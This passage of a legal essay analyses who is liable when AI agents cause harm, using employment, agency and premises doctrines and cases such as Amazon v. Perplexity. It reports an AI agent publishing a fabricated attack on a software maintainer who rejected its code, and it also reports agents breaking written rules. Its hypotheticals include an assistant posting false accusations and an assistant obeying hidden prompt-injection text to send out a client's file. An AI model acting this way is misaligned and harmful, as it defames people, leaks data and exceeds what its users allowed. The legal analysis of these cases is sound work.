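An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs only if they fall within the scope of employment. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart had knocked down a pedestrian in London. The judge told the jury that the driver's master was liable if the driver had gone out of his way while on his master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own". American lawyers call the smaller deviation a detour, such as when a driver stops for coffee between deliveries. A driver who takes the van to the beach for the weekend is on a frolic.

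An employee who breaks the employer's rules is not necessarily on a frolic. A bouncer who punches a customer while clearing the room is still doing the bar's work, even if the bar told him never to hit anyone. Under the Restatement, an employee leaves the scope of employment when he follows an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of his employer.

English courts look for a close connection between the wrong and the job, but the employee's purpose matters there too. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an internal auditor published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company.

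### Workers with two employers

When one business lends a worker to another, a court may have to decide which of them answers for the worker's wrongs. Lawyers call this the borrowed-servant problem. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a Liverpool harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a company that loaded ships, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The hire contract described the driver as the loading company's employee, but the House of Lords held the harbour board liable because the loading company could tell the driver which cargo to move but not how to work the crane.

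Courts once assumed that only one employer could be liable. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through ducting in a factory, broke a sprinkler pipe and caused a flood. One firm had supplied him, and another firm's supervisor was also overseeing the work. The English Court of Appeal held both firms liable because both were entitled to stop him.

By this reasoning, the consultant is like the company that loaded the ships, because she names the destination and the travel firm determines how the assistant searches, pays and writes to people. A large business customer might be closer to the *Viasystems* firms if it wrote its own standing instructions for the assistant and had its staff watch the assistant work. The model provider is harder to place because it can refuse requests or cut off service, but usually has no supervisor watching this particular job.

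### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao offers the most detailed scheme for applying these doctrines to AI agents. It relies on the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the AI agent's actions and any approvals. It also draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains acting together as having plans that fit one another, as when one person scrapes a wall so that another can paint it. People treat software as though it shared plans in this sense, though Yao does not claim that it does, and harm tends to follow when the AI agent's actions differ from what the user had in mind.

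Yao would have a court classify the harmful step, rather than the whole incident, by putting four questions to the log:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of intermediate goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as an ordinary means to an end?
- Was the step within the AI agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
- Did the AI agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible, affecting a third party or creating a legal obligation?

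If a chain connects the goal to the step, the AI agent was collaborating with the user, even if it chose a forbidden means. If no chain connects them, or the AI agent adopted a new final aim that it never proposed to the user, Yao calls the step autonomous drift. Crossing a high-risk boundary does not change the classification, but it means the system should have stopped to ask for confirmation.

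| Kind of interaction | Yao's example | Doctrine | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: a person controls each step | A search query | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaboration: a person sets the goal and the AI agent chooses the means | The Davos sponsorship | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
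| Collaboration: the AI system advises and a person acts | Lawyers filing a brief with invented cases | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | Shared, depending on what the system disclosed |
| Autonomous drift: the AI system replaces the goal | A companion chatbot that encourages self-harm | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

The invented cases come from *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers cited court opinions that ChatGPT had made up and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Yao would hold the developer partly responsible if the interface had presented the opinions as retrieved documents. If the interface had labelled them as unverified and included an instruction to check a legal database, Yao would place most of the blame on the lawyers.

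The scheme depends on records that a likely defendant often controls. Yao would therefore let courts draw inferences against a company whose logs are missing or selective, or make the company disprove the claim.

### Whether the user has hired a contractor

The second row of the table is open to challenge. Yao reasons that a user who asks an AI agent for a speaking slot does not choose the contacts, the messages or the terms. The user controls the result and the agent controls the means, much as a customer and an independent contractor do, so the user should not automatically be liable for harm caused by the means.

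This treats control as something the user must have exercised, but courts ask what control the hirer was entitled to exercise. A user who can rewrite the instructions, withdraw a tool or stop the work halfway has some right to control the means, even if she types one sentence and leaves the agent to work. How much she has depends on the product. The consultant controls little beyond her budget and whether to cancel, while someone who installs an AI agent on his own computer can change nearly everything about how it works.

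An independent contractor is also usually a business with money or insurance, so the victim still has someone to sue if the hirer is not liable. An AI agent has neither money nor insurance. Yao would have the victim sue the developer or deployer instead, but then that company takes the contractor's role and the software is closer to the company's employee.

If a consultant telephones a travel agency and one of its clerks libels a hotel, the agency is liable for the libel and the consultant is not. The same should hold if software replaces the clerk. But a user who runs an AI agent himself has not hired an agency, and his position is much closer to that of the clerk's employer.

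Yao's version would also discourage users from supervising their AI agents. A consultant who reads and approves every message may be liable for the means she approved, while one who leaves the assistant running unsupervised overnight has a better defence. Contractor law has the same weakness, since a landowner who starts directing the scaffolders can become liable for their work. The weakness matters less on a building site, where a competent builder supervises his own workers.

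Yao suggests that a user may bear more of the loss if they knowingly switch off confirmation steps or grant blanket authority to spend money or sign contracts. A user who picks a product that never had confirmation steps hasn't switched them off, but ordinary negligence could still apply, because a court can ask whether a reasonable person would have let this AI agent do this task unsupervised.

### Whether software can go on a frolic

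When an AI agent abandons the user's goal, Yao calls this a computational frolic. In Yao's account, the user's vicarious liability then ends completely, and the developer becomes strictly liable for designing a system that could drift without checking back.

Yao's main example draws on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot. The user was the person harmed, so he had no liability for Yao's rule to remove. The rule makes a difference only when a drifting AI agent injures someone other than the user.

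Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that AI agents "have no frolics to engage in" because people create them to carry out tasks. In her view, this is true even when an agent carries out a task in a way nobody wanted, so the principal should answer for everything the agent does.

Lior bases this on purposes that humans have coded into the software. Language models don't quite work that way, since training can produce tendencies that nobody wrote or intended. The reason for the frolic rule supports her conclusion better. Employees have private lives. The employer gains nothing from the driver's trip to the beach and has no right to forbid the driver to visit beaches, so it is fair to treat the trip as the driver's own affair. If an AI agent stops doing what its user asked, it has malfunctioned. It has no private life, so the harm can't be treated as its own affair.

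If the user had no way to foresee or prevent the malfunction, that is a good reason not to call her negligent, but it doesn't require finding that the software was on a frolic. Using the frolic label would also have the perverse effect of giving the user a stronger defence the more bizarrely the AI agent behaved.

The label could also leave some victims with nobody to sue. American product liability generally covers bodily injury and property damage. If an AI agent drifts into ruining someone's reputation, the user would not be liable under Yao's rule, and strict product liability would probably not apply to the developer either.

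Lior would treat as the principal whoever had the greatest ability to affect the AI agent through monitoring, supervision and guidance, which may not be the user. The principal is usually the developer while a technology is new, and more often the operator or owner as its use spreads. If several people qualify, each would be liable for the whole loss. For the hosted booking assistant, Lior and Yao would probably both hold a company responsible before the consultant. They disagree most about people who run their own AI agents.

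### Rules against blaming the machine

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, takes the simplest position, that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them. A company that would be liable for a human writer's mistakes should be liable for the same mistakes made by software. Otherwise, he argues, companies would have a reason to replace people with AI systems to escape responsibility for errors.

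Two rulings support him on companies' own statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline refused to pay it. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves, but the court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

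In both cases a company published the statements on its own pages. Lee, Ryan and colleagues note in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026) that *Moffatt* was a simple consumer dispute and does not bind American courts. Neither ruling concerned a customer who gave software a task and later learned what it had done to a stranger.

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the system's autonomy as a defence, so it applies to users as well as companies. Other defences remain open, including arguments about foreseeability. The statute does not create strict liability or specify which of the three groups should pay.

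A user in California who blamed a computational frolic would come close to raising the forbidden defence. She might reply that she is only denying the victim's claim, because a victim who claims vicarious liability has to prove scope of employment. It is unclear whether a court would accept this. The statute plainly allows her to argue that she could not have foreseen the harm, so that argument would be safer.

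Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also objected to blaming the software when he spoke at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson said if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson also claimed that when AI companies have said a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told.

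That is not true of every incident. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS coding agent broke its written rules without exceeding its access. Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his record suggests a narrower view than the slogan does. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought a company should be liable for a customer's misuse only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law.

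Treating an AI agent as a tool binds its user in contract, because the tool's messages count as hers, but it does not settle who pays for a tort. If the head flies off a hammer and hits a passer-by, the person holding the hammer is liable only if he was careless, and the maker may be liable if the hammer was defective. But an employer is liable for an employee's negligence even when the employer is not at fault. If the law treats AI agents as tools, a company that replaces a clerk with one could therefore end up with less liability than before, which is the outcome Schneier wants to prevent. To avoid it, courts would have to hold companies vicariously liable for their AI agents, by analogy with employees, or demand a great deal of care from companies that use them.

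President Trump's administration prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that experts doubt existing American law covers AI agents that go rogue.

### Wrongs that require a state of mind

Liability is most doubtful where a claimant has to prove intention or knowledge. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in 2026 that American hacking laws fit AI agents poorly. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he agreed that AI agents do not act independently of their creators. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that a person intentionally accessed a computer, and the person who set the task may not have intended that access.

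In Mukherjee and Chang's copyright example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further AI agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the software, and the user and the developer can each base a defence on what it did by itself. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it. The developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many legitimate uses.

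One proposal is to treat features of the software as evidence about the people behind it. How firmly the software pursued a goal would indicate their intention, its ability to predict consequences would indicate their foresight, and its safeguards would indicate how much care they took. The inference from safeguards is the most convincing, because somebody chose or omitted them. The software's persistence in pursuing a result is much weaker evidence that a person wanted it.

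In a Stanford white paper that Lee and colleagues summarise, Daniel Gervais and John Nay call AI systems "phantom agents" because their actions have legal effects but the systems cannot bear responsibility. They argue that courts have never needed to see inside a mind to find intent, because judges infer it from conduct and impute it to companies, which have no minds. A court could likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular rule and attribute that conduct to a person or company.

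Gervais and Nay suggest five factors to help a court decide whether to treat an AI system's act as intentional: how far the system went beyond what a human directed, how persistently it pursued its goal past obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to trust it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. The factors are less useful for deciding whose intention it was. The candidates Gervais and Nay name include developers, deployers, integrators and users, and an obvious basis for choosing among them is how much control each one had.

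### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent attacked a software maintainer, and the case tests these ideas on someone who ran the agent himself. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. An account called MJ Rathbun offered a small code improvement, which Willison (2026) describes as clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set aside that job for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

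In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent's post was about 1,100 words long and contained obvious fabrications. The post did some damage, and he estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

The operator came forward anonymously several days later and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had set up OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, on a separate virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so no provider saw everything the AI agent did. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After learning of the angry reaction, the operator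 told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the post appeared.

The text file that set the AI agent's personality described the agent as a programming "God", told it not to back down when it was right, and invited it to rewrite the file as it learned. The operator did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh, the victim, had no access to the full logs. He estimates a 75 per cent chance that the AI agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI agent.

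If the operator ordered the attack, the operator is clearly responsible, because he or she published it through a tool. If the operator told the truth and did not order it, Yao divides the incident into stages. The operator and the AI agent were collaborating when the work began, and the agent moved towards drift when it turned criticism of its code into a personal attack. Publishing the attack also raised the question of why no human had to review it first. Yao would make the operator's share of liability depend on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether he or she ignored warning signs. The main liability might still fall on a developer or deployer that allowed unreviewed publication.

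In this case the operator was also the deployer. He or she chose the models, opened the accounts, gave the AI agent a blog and discouraged it from asking questions. The operator kept the right to control the agent even after telling it to respond without asking, just as a manager who tells a press officer to use her judgement is still her boss. The makers of OpenClaw and the model providers influenced how the AI agent behaved, but none of them set it to work on matplotlib.

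The attack does not look much like a frolic either. The operator had told the AI agent to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, and Shambaugh reads the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting one. A human employee who did this would resemble the bouncer who punched a customer while clearing the bar. If courts applied the scope-of-employment rule to the agent as they do to people, the operator would therefore be liable.

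To win an American defamation claim, Shambaugh would still have to identify the operator. An accusation of prejudice may count as opinion, which the law protects, so he would need to rely on the false statements of fact. He would also have to prove fault, which for a private person usually means negligence. The operator's instructions make negligence fairly easy to argue. If a court treated him as a public figure, he would have to show that the publisher knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the risk that they were, which is hard to prove against an operator who never read them.

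The operator's conduct afterwards may be easier to judge. Under section 577 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person can be liable for intentionally and unreasonably failing to remove defamatory material that he knows is on display on property under his control. A court that extended this rule to a blog could consider what the operator did after learning about the post, without having to decide what the AI agent intended. The post stayed online even after the AI agent had published an apology.

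### Version (d): the false accusation

In version (d), the booking assistant posts a false claim that a hotel steals from its guests. Suppose the post appears on a review site under the consultant's name. In the United States, federal law generally protects the site from liability for what others post, so the hotel has to bring any claim against the people behind the assistant.

If the log showed that the assistant posted the accusation to press the hotel for a discount, Yao's scheme would treat the post as an unauthorised means to the consultant's goal. The contractor analogy would then suggest that the travel firm is liable. If the log showed no connection between the post and the trip, the post would count as drift, and the developer would be liable. The consultant would not be liable in either case unless she had approved the post or knowingly given the assistant freedom to publish in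 her name.

The better-founded version of the contractor analogy reaches much the same result more directly. She hired a travel firm, which used software where it might have used a clerk. She had a right to cancel the trip but little say in how the assistant wrote to people. If the firm's clerk had posted the accusation to get her a better price, the firm would have been vicariously liable, and Schneier argues that using software should not improve the firm's position.

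A court unwilling to extend vicarious liability could still find the firm negligent. A travel assistant has little need to publish reviews, and the firm could have withheld that power or required the consultant's approval for each post. The claim against the model provider is weaker, unless the model was unusually prone to inventing accusations and the provider failed to warn the firm.

The hotel's most direct argument against the consultant is that the accusation appeared under her name. If her assistant's posts count as her own, as its purchases might, she published it. But defamation generally also requires fault, and it is hard to call her careless if she asked the assistant to arrange a trip and did not know it could post reviews. The answer would change if she had seen it post an angry review the month before and let it carry on, or if she had found the accusation and left it up when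 she could have deleted it.

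## Premises liability: websites and computing environments as places

In version (e), the booking assistant follows hidden instructions that a stranger has put on a web page and sends him a client's file. The stranger is liable, but the client may never find him. The client could instead try to sue whoever controlled the place where the danger lay, which would be a claim in premises liability. A shopper who slips on spilled oil can bring such a claim against the shop, and a tenant attacked by a robber in an unlit hallway can bring one against the landlord. To allow one over an AI agent, a court would have to decide which part of the system counts as the place and who has entered it.

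### Who is responsible for a place

The duty falls on the possessor of land, who may not be its owner. Under section 328E of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the possessor is whoever occupies the land and intends to control it. Someone who moves out remains the possessor until another person takes over.

An owner who leases out a property can therefore lose the duty along with possession. In *Fleurrey v. Department of Aging and Independent Living* (2023), a 54-year-old man whose disabilities made it hard for him to recognise danger drowned in an unfenced pond 100 feet from the house where he lived with a carer. His sister sued the landlord, who had leased the property to the carers, arguing that the landlord knew or should have known that a severely disabled person would live there. The Vermont Supreme Court rejected her claim because foreseeing the harm did not by itself give the landlord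 a duty. Justice Eaton relied on a 1917 case in which the court had based liability on the power to prevent the injury by making repairs, a power that rests mainly with whoever has possession and control.

Under English law, a place can have several occupiers, the term for possessors. In *Wheat v E Lacon & Co* (1966), a brewery owned a pub and employed a manager, who lived upstairs with his wife. One of her paying guests fell to his death on the back stairs, where the handrail stopped short of the bottom and the light had no bulb. The House of Lords held that the brewery and the manager were both occupiers, and that each one's duty depended on how much control it had. The brewery was responsible for the structure of the stairs, while the manager was better placed to deal with the lighting. Neither had been careless, because the stairs were safe enough when lit and a stranger had probably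 taken the bulb.

### What visitors can expect

American courts traditionally sorted visitors into three groups. An invitee, such as a customer in a shop, could expect the possessor to take reasonable care to make the place safe. A licensee, such as a dinner guest, could generally expect a warning about hidden dangers the host knew about. A trespasser could expect very little protection.

Under section 343 of the Restatement, a possessor is liable to an invitee for a dangerous condition if he knows about it, or would discover it with reasonable care, and should realise that the risk is unreasonable. He must also have reason to expect that visitors will not notice the danger or will fail to protect themselves, and must have failed to take reasonable care to protect them. He is usually not liable for an obvious danger, unless he should have expected it to hurt someone anyway.

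In *Miller v. General Motors* (1990), a case in Open Casebook's *Premises Liability*, a 20-year-old on a canoe trip climbed onto the balcony of a riverside pumphouse and grabbed a live wire. A jury awarded him a total of $3 million, but an Illinois appeals court reversed the award. Illinois landowners owed undiscovered trespassers only a duty not to injure them wilfully or wantonly, and there was no evidence that General Motors knew of anyone having climbed up there before.

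The court also listed exceptions that American judges had developed. Many judges require reasonable care from an owner who knows that people regularly cross a small area, such as a path over a railway line. Many also require an owner who discovers a trespasser to warn him of hidden dangers, and no owner may set a trap.

In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap handle that his host knew about. California's highest court replaced the three groups with a single test of whether the possessor had acted reasonably, with the visitor's status as one factor. Many states adopted at least part of this approach. Illinois kept its old rule on trespassers by statute, and California later limited claims by people hurt while committing serious crimes.

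### Crimes by strangers

Normally nobody has a legal duty to protect another person from a criminal. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an intruder had attacked Sarah Kline in the shared hallway of her apartment building in Washington, after a series of similar crimes there. A federal appeals court held that the landlord had a duty to take precautions, because the tenants could not guard the hallways themselves and the police could not patrol them. The decision is consistent with *Fleurrey*, because Kline's landlord had kept control of the hallway, while the landlord in *Fleurrey* had handed over the whole property.

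Landlords and shops do not have to prevent every crime. *Everything New is Old Again* (Putnam and Martin, 2025) explains that courts weigh the cost of a precaution against how foreseeable the crime was and how much harm it could do. Texas courts have looked for earlier crimes on or near the premises, while New Jersey's highest court no longer requires earlier incidents of the same kind. A defendant whose security met the normal standard for its business and location usually has a strong defense.

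### Virtual worlds as premises

Putnam and Martin want courts to apply these rules to the metaverse, the three-dimensional online spaces that companies such as Meta build and people enter with headsets. Users have suffered harassment, fraud and sexual exploitation there. Because anyone can open an account quickly and anonymously, victims and the police can rarely identify the wrongdoer. In Putnam and Martin's view, the company is in the position of Kline's landlord because it invites everyone in, profits from their presence and designs the space.

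Premises liability rests partly on the possessor's superior knowledge. A shopkeeper can discover a loose floorboard that a customer would not see before stepping on it, and a platform's operator knows far more than its users about how people behave in its spaces and which design choices encourage abuse.

They also want courts to apply a constructive knowledge standard, under which a possessor is responsible for what a reasonable inspection would have revealed. Otherwise a company could avoid liability by not inspecting. They cite Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned in 2019 and found that the company had dismantled safety and reporting structures at Instagram.

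The doctrine of attractive nuisance protects children, even if they are trespassing. In 1873 the US Supreme Court accepted that a railway could be liable to a child hurt while playing on an unguarded turntable. A possessor of land who has reason to expect children must take reasonable care to protect them from dangers they are too young to understand. Meta's Horizon Worlds was nominally closed to under-18s in 2021, but researchers found minors there on 66 of 100 short visits.

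The main legal obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Putnam and Martin answer that a premises claim concerns how a company runs a place, not what somebody said in it. The promoter of a political rally must keep the stands from collapsing, whatever the politician says from the stage. Putnam and Martin concede that the line between speech and conduct is harder to draw online, where every act is also a transmission.

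Courts have disagreed about similar arguments. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed claims against social media companies over missing parental controls and poor tools for reporting predators to continue. Other courts have used Section 230 to dismiss design claims when another user caused the harm. Describing a platform as a building is unlikely to persuade a judge who sees the claim as an attack on the platform's failure to remove posts, so the premises argument would probably meet the same resistance.

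### Hidden text as a danger on a website

If a website is a place, prompt injection looks like a concealed danger in it. An attacker can write instructions in text the same colour as the background, which a person doesn't see but an AI agent reads and may obey. A site owner who writes such text has set a trap, and one who finds it and leaves it there has ignored a danger that visitors could not be expected to notice.

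The case against an honest site is weaker when a stranger has hidden an instruction to AI agents in a hotel review. A shop can have someone check the aisles every hour, but a large review site receives posts faster than its staff can read them. The site could use a program to strip invisible formatting from every post, which costs little money and does not require anyone to judge what the post says. That would not stop an attacker who wrote the instruction in visible text and made it sound like a normal review.

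The same sentence on a website may also mislead one model and have no effect on another, whereas a loose stair is a danger to everybody. A model provider can test which texts its model follows, while the site's owner may not know which models read the page. Superior knowledge is the strongest part of Putnam and Martin's case against platforms, but here it counts in the site's favour.

The doctrine of attractive nuisance fits AI agents poorly, even though an agent, like a small child, may not recognise danger. The doctrine exists partly because nobody can watch children all the time, whereas an AI agent goes where its deployer's program allows, and the deployer can limit what it can do there. Making every website safe for agents would also cost far more than improving the agents.

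In the United States, Section 230 would probably defeat most claims against a website over text that somebody else posted. Harassment in a virtual room may count as conduct, but a prompt injection consists entirely of words, so a claim for failing to remove it comes very close to treating the site as a publisher. The claimant's best argument would be that the site should have stripped invisible formatting, because that duty concerns how the site works and applies to every post.

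Comparing a website to a building also puts the harm in the wrong place. When an AI agent "visits" a page, the site's server sends a copy to the computer where the agent is running, and the hidden text takes effect there. The hidden text is more like a forged letter that a shop has passed on with its post than a hole in the shop's floor.

### The AI agent's working environment as the premises

The hidden text reaches the assistant mainly on the travel firm's server, where the assistant's program runs. If that server is the premises, the hidden text is the intruder and the consultant is a tenant whose belongings are inside. The firm resembles the landlord in Kline because it can stop the program from sending files to an unfamiliar address after the program has read an outside page, while the consultant sees only a chat window. The firm's superior knowledge also counts against it, since it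 can see what its customers' assistants read and send.

The firm could hardly call the attack unforeseeable, since Singapore's guidance to businesses already warns about prompt injection. In a state that required earlier incidents nearby to prove foreseeability, the firm might argue that nobody had attacked its own assistant before. Judges would then have to decide what "nearby" means for software. An attack on another firm's assistant built on the same model seems closer than a burglary in the same street, because the same text may work on both assistants.

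Constructive knowledge would matter most when a company did not know about a weakness in its own environment, such as the internet connection that Anthropic missed in its tests. A possessor could not rely on that ignorance if a reasonable inspection would have revealed the connection. However, premises liability mainly protects people who enter the premises, and the harm in those tests occurred outside the environment.

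*Wheat v Lacon* suits this arrangement because several companies can have some control over the same environment. The travel firm chooses the tools and permissions, so it would be responsible for letting a travel assistant email client files. The model provider would be responsible for how easily its model mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction. A cloud company that rents out machines and leaves customers to run them is closer to the landlord in *Fleurrey*. If the assistant ran on the consultant's laptop, she would be an occupier too, though she would have no control over how the provider trained the model.

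But the travel firm plays a larger part in the harm than Kline's landlord did, because the firm's own program sends the file, whereas the landlord failed to stop an attacker. The firm is more like the employer of a doorman who gives a tenant's key to a stranger with a plausible story. The tenant could sue that employer for the doorman's carelessness without relying on any special rule about premises.

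### The AI agent as a visitor

Website owners more often see AI agents as intruders. The leading American case is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that let people manage their accounts on several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

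Facebook sued Power under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, compared Power to a man who wants to borrow jewellery from a friend's safe-deposit box. The friend lends him the key, but he brings a shotgun to the bank, so the bank throws him out and bans him. Even if the friend still agrees, he can't go back without the bank's permission, because the friend controls the box but the bank controls the building. The court held that Power had likewise broken the law by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook withdrew its permission.

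The comparison with physical premises works only where a website restricts access, for example with a password. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit thought the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) probably did not prohibit a company from copying profiles that anyone could see without a password. Most web pages don't require one, so their owners have much less power under the CFAA to keep an AI agent out.

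### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes the web browser Comet. Comet includes an AI agent, the Assistant, that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. According to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*, Amazon compared this to trespass and complained that Comet disguised itself as Google's Chrome browser.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order while the case continued. She followed *Power Ventures* in reasoning that the users had given permission but Amazon had not. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.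 The order never came into force because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold later in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step, and the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. Power's systems, by contrast, had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without going through a user's machine. The court concluded that the user had entered Amazon's site with Perplexity's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity.

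The court did not accept that the Assistant could be a visitor in its own right, calling it "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal statute could make ordinary users of AI agents criminals. They said they were not deciding whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and a footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service.

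The ruling is a reasonable reading of the statute but a poor guide to who controls an AI agent. Perplexity's servers worked out each step, and the user's computer carried it out. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the case, thinks the court was right because users operate the tool. A software industry association backed Amazon's request for a rehearing, complaining that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

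If liability depends on the route the messages take, a company can reduce its liability by sending them through its customers' machines, even if it directs the AI agent just as closely. Cooley notes that the result might change if a company exercised more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. The consultant's booking assistant runs on the travel firm's server and contacts hotels from there, so the firm's position is closer to Power's than Perplexity's was. A hotel chain that had banned the assistant from its customers' accounts could argue that the firm itself had accessed them.

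MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September to reconsider the ruling. Amazon returned to the trial court on 21 September with an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showing customers a message that an unauthorised AI agent had breached the terms they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse, too, does not identify itself while browsing.

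Amazon's turn to contract law could put more of the risk on users, because if the user is the one who enters the site, the user also breaks its rules. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring hacking or other claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that people could face serious legal trouble for not checking whether each site they visit permits their software, but he also sees why the law might respect a site owner's clear refusal.

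A ban on AI agents could also weaken a user's claim if hidden text on the site harmed her. Someone who sends an AI agent to a site that forbids it resembles a trespasser, and in a state like Illinois a landowner owes trespassers little care. The exception for well-used paths might still help her, because the operator of a large site who keeps finding AI agents in its logs knows they come. The operator could answer that it had tried to keep them out, as Amazon did with Muse.

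### Version (e): the client's file

The client in version (e) did not visit the web page or use the travel firm's server, and lost $30,000 but was not physically injured. Section 343 covers only physical harm to invitees, so an American court would have to change it considerably to apply it to this loss.

English law comes slightly closer. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 applies to ships and vehicles as well as buildings, and it covers damage to property on the premises even if the owner of the property never went there. If a leaking roof destroyed a client's papers in a visitor's briefcase, the client could have a claim. But in version (e) the client still has the file, undamaged, and the loss comes from a stranger having read it.

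The client would therefore have to sue for ordinary negligence, which often doesn't cover purely financial loss, or for breach of confidence or contract. A judge could still use the premises cases to decide whether a defendant had to guard against a stranger's crime and what it should have known.

If the stranger who hid the text also owned the page, there is no innocent site owner to sue. If he hid it in a review on somebody else's site, Section 230 would probably protect that site in the United States.

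The travel firm is the most promising defendant. It gave one program access to private files, let it read pages anyone could have written, and allowed it to send email. Requiring the consultant's approval before a client file went to a new address would have taken her a few seconds. Section 230 probably would not help the firm, because the client's complaint is that the firm's program sent the file, and the firm did not publish the hidden text. The firm's best defence would be that it took the usual precautions and that none stops every prompt injection. Judges have accepted similar arguments from landlords who fitted good locks, but letting an assistant email client files to strangers without approval looks more like fitting no lock.

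The model provider's liability depends on how easily the hidden text would have fooled comparable models and on what the provider had told the firm about the risk. The provider did not choose to connect the model to client files, but it was better placed than anyone else to know how the model responds to such text.

The client's relationship is with the consultant, who had agreed to look after the file or at least keep it confidential. She could not have seen the hidden text or controlled what the assistant did after reading it, but she did control which folders she connected. Similarly, a tenant who lets a courier into her flat is not responsible for the building's locks, but she may be responsible for leaving a client's papers in the hall. The consultant may therefore owe something even if the firm owes more, and a court would have to decide separately how to divide the $30,000.

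## How much control users, deployers and providers have in practice

Bailment, agency law and premises liability all assume that someone controls the thing, the worker or the place. Whether someone controls an AI agent depends on who has the technical means to see, change or stop each part of it, and on whether they use them. Most measurements of this control come from coding agents, because programmers were the first to use AI agents in large numbers.

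### Who can see, change and stop each layer

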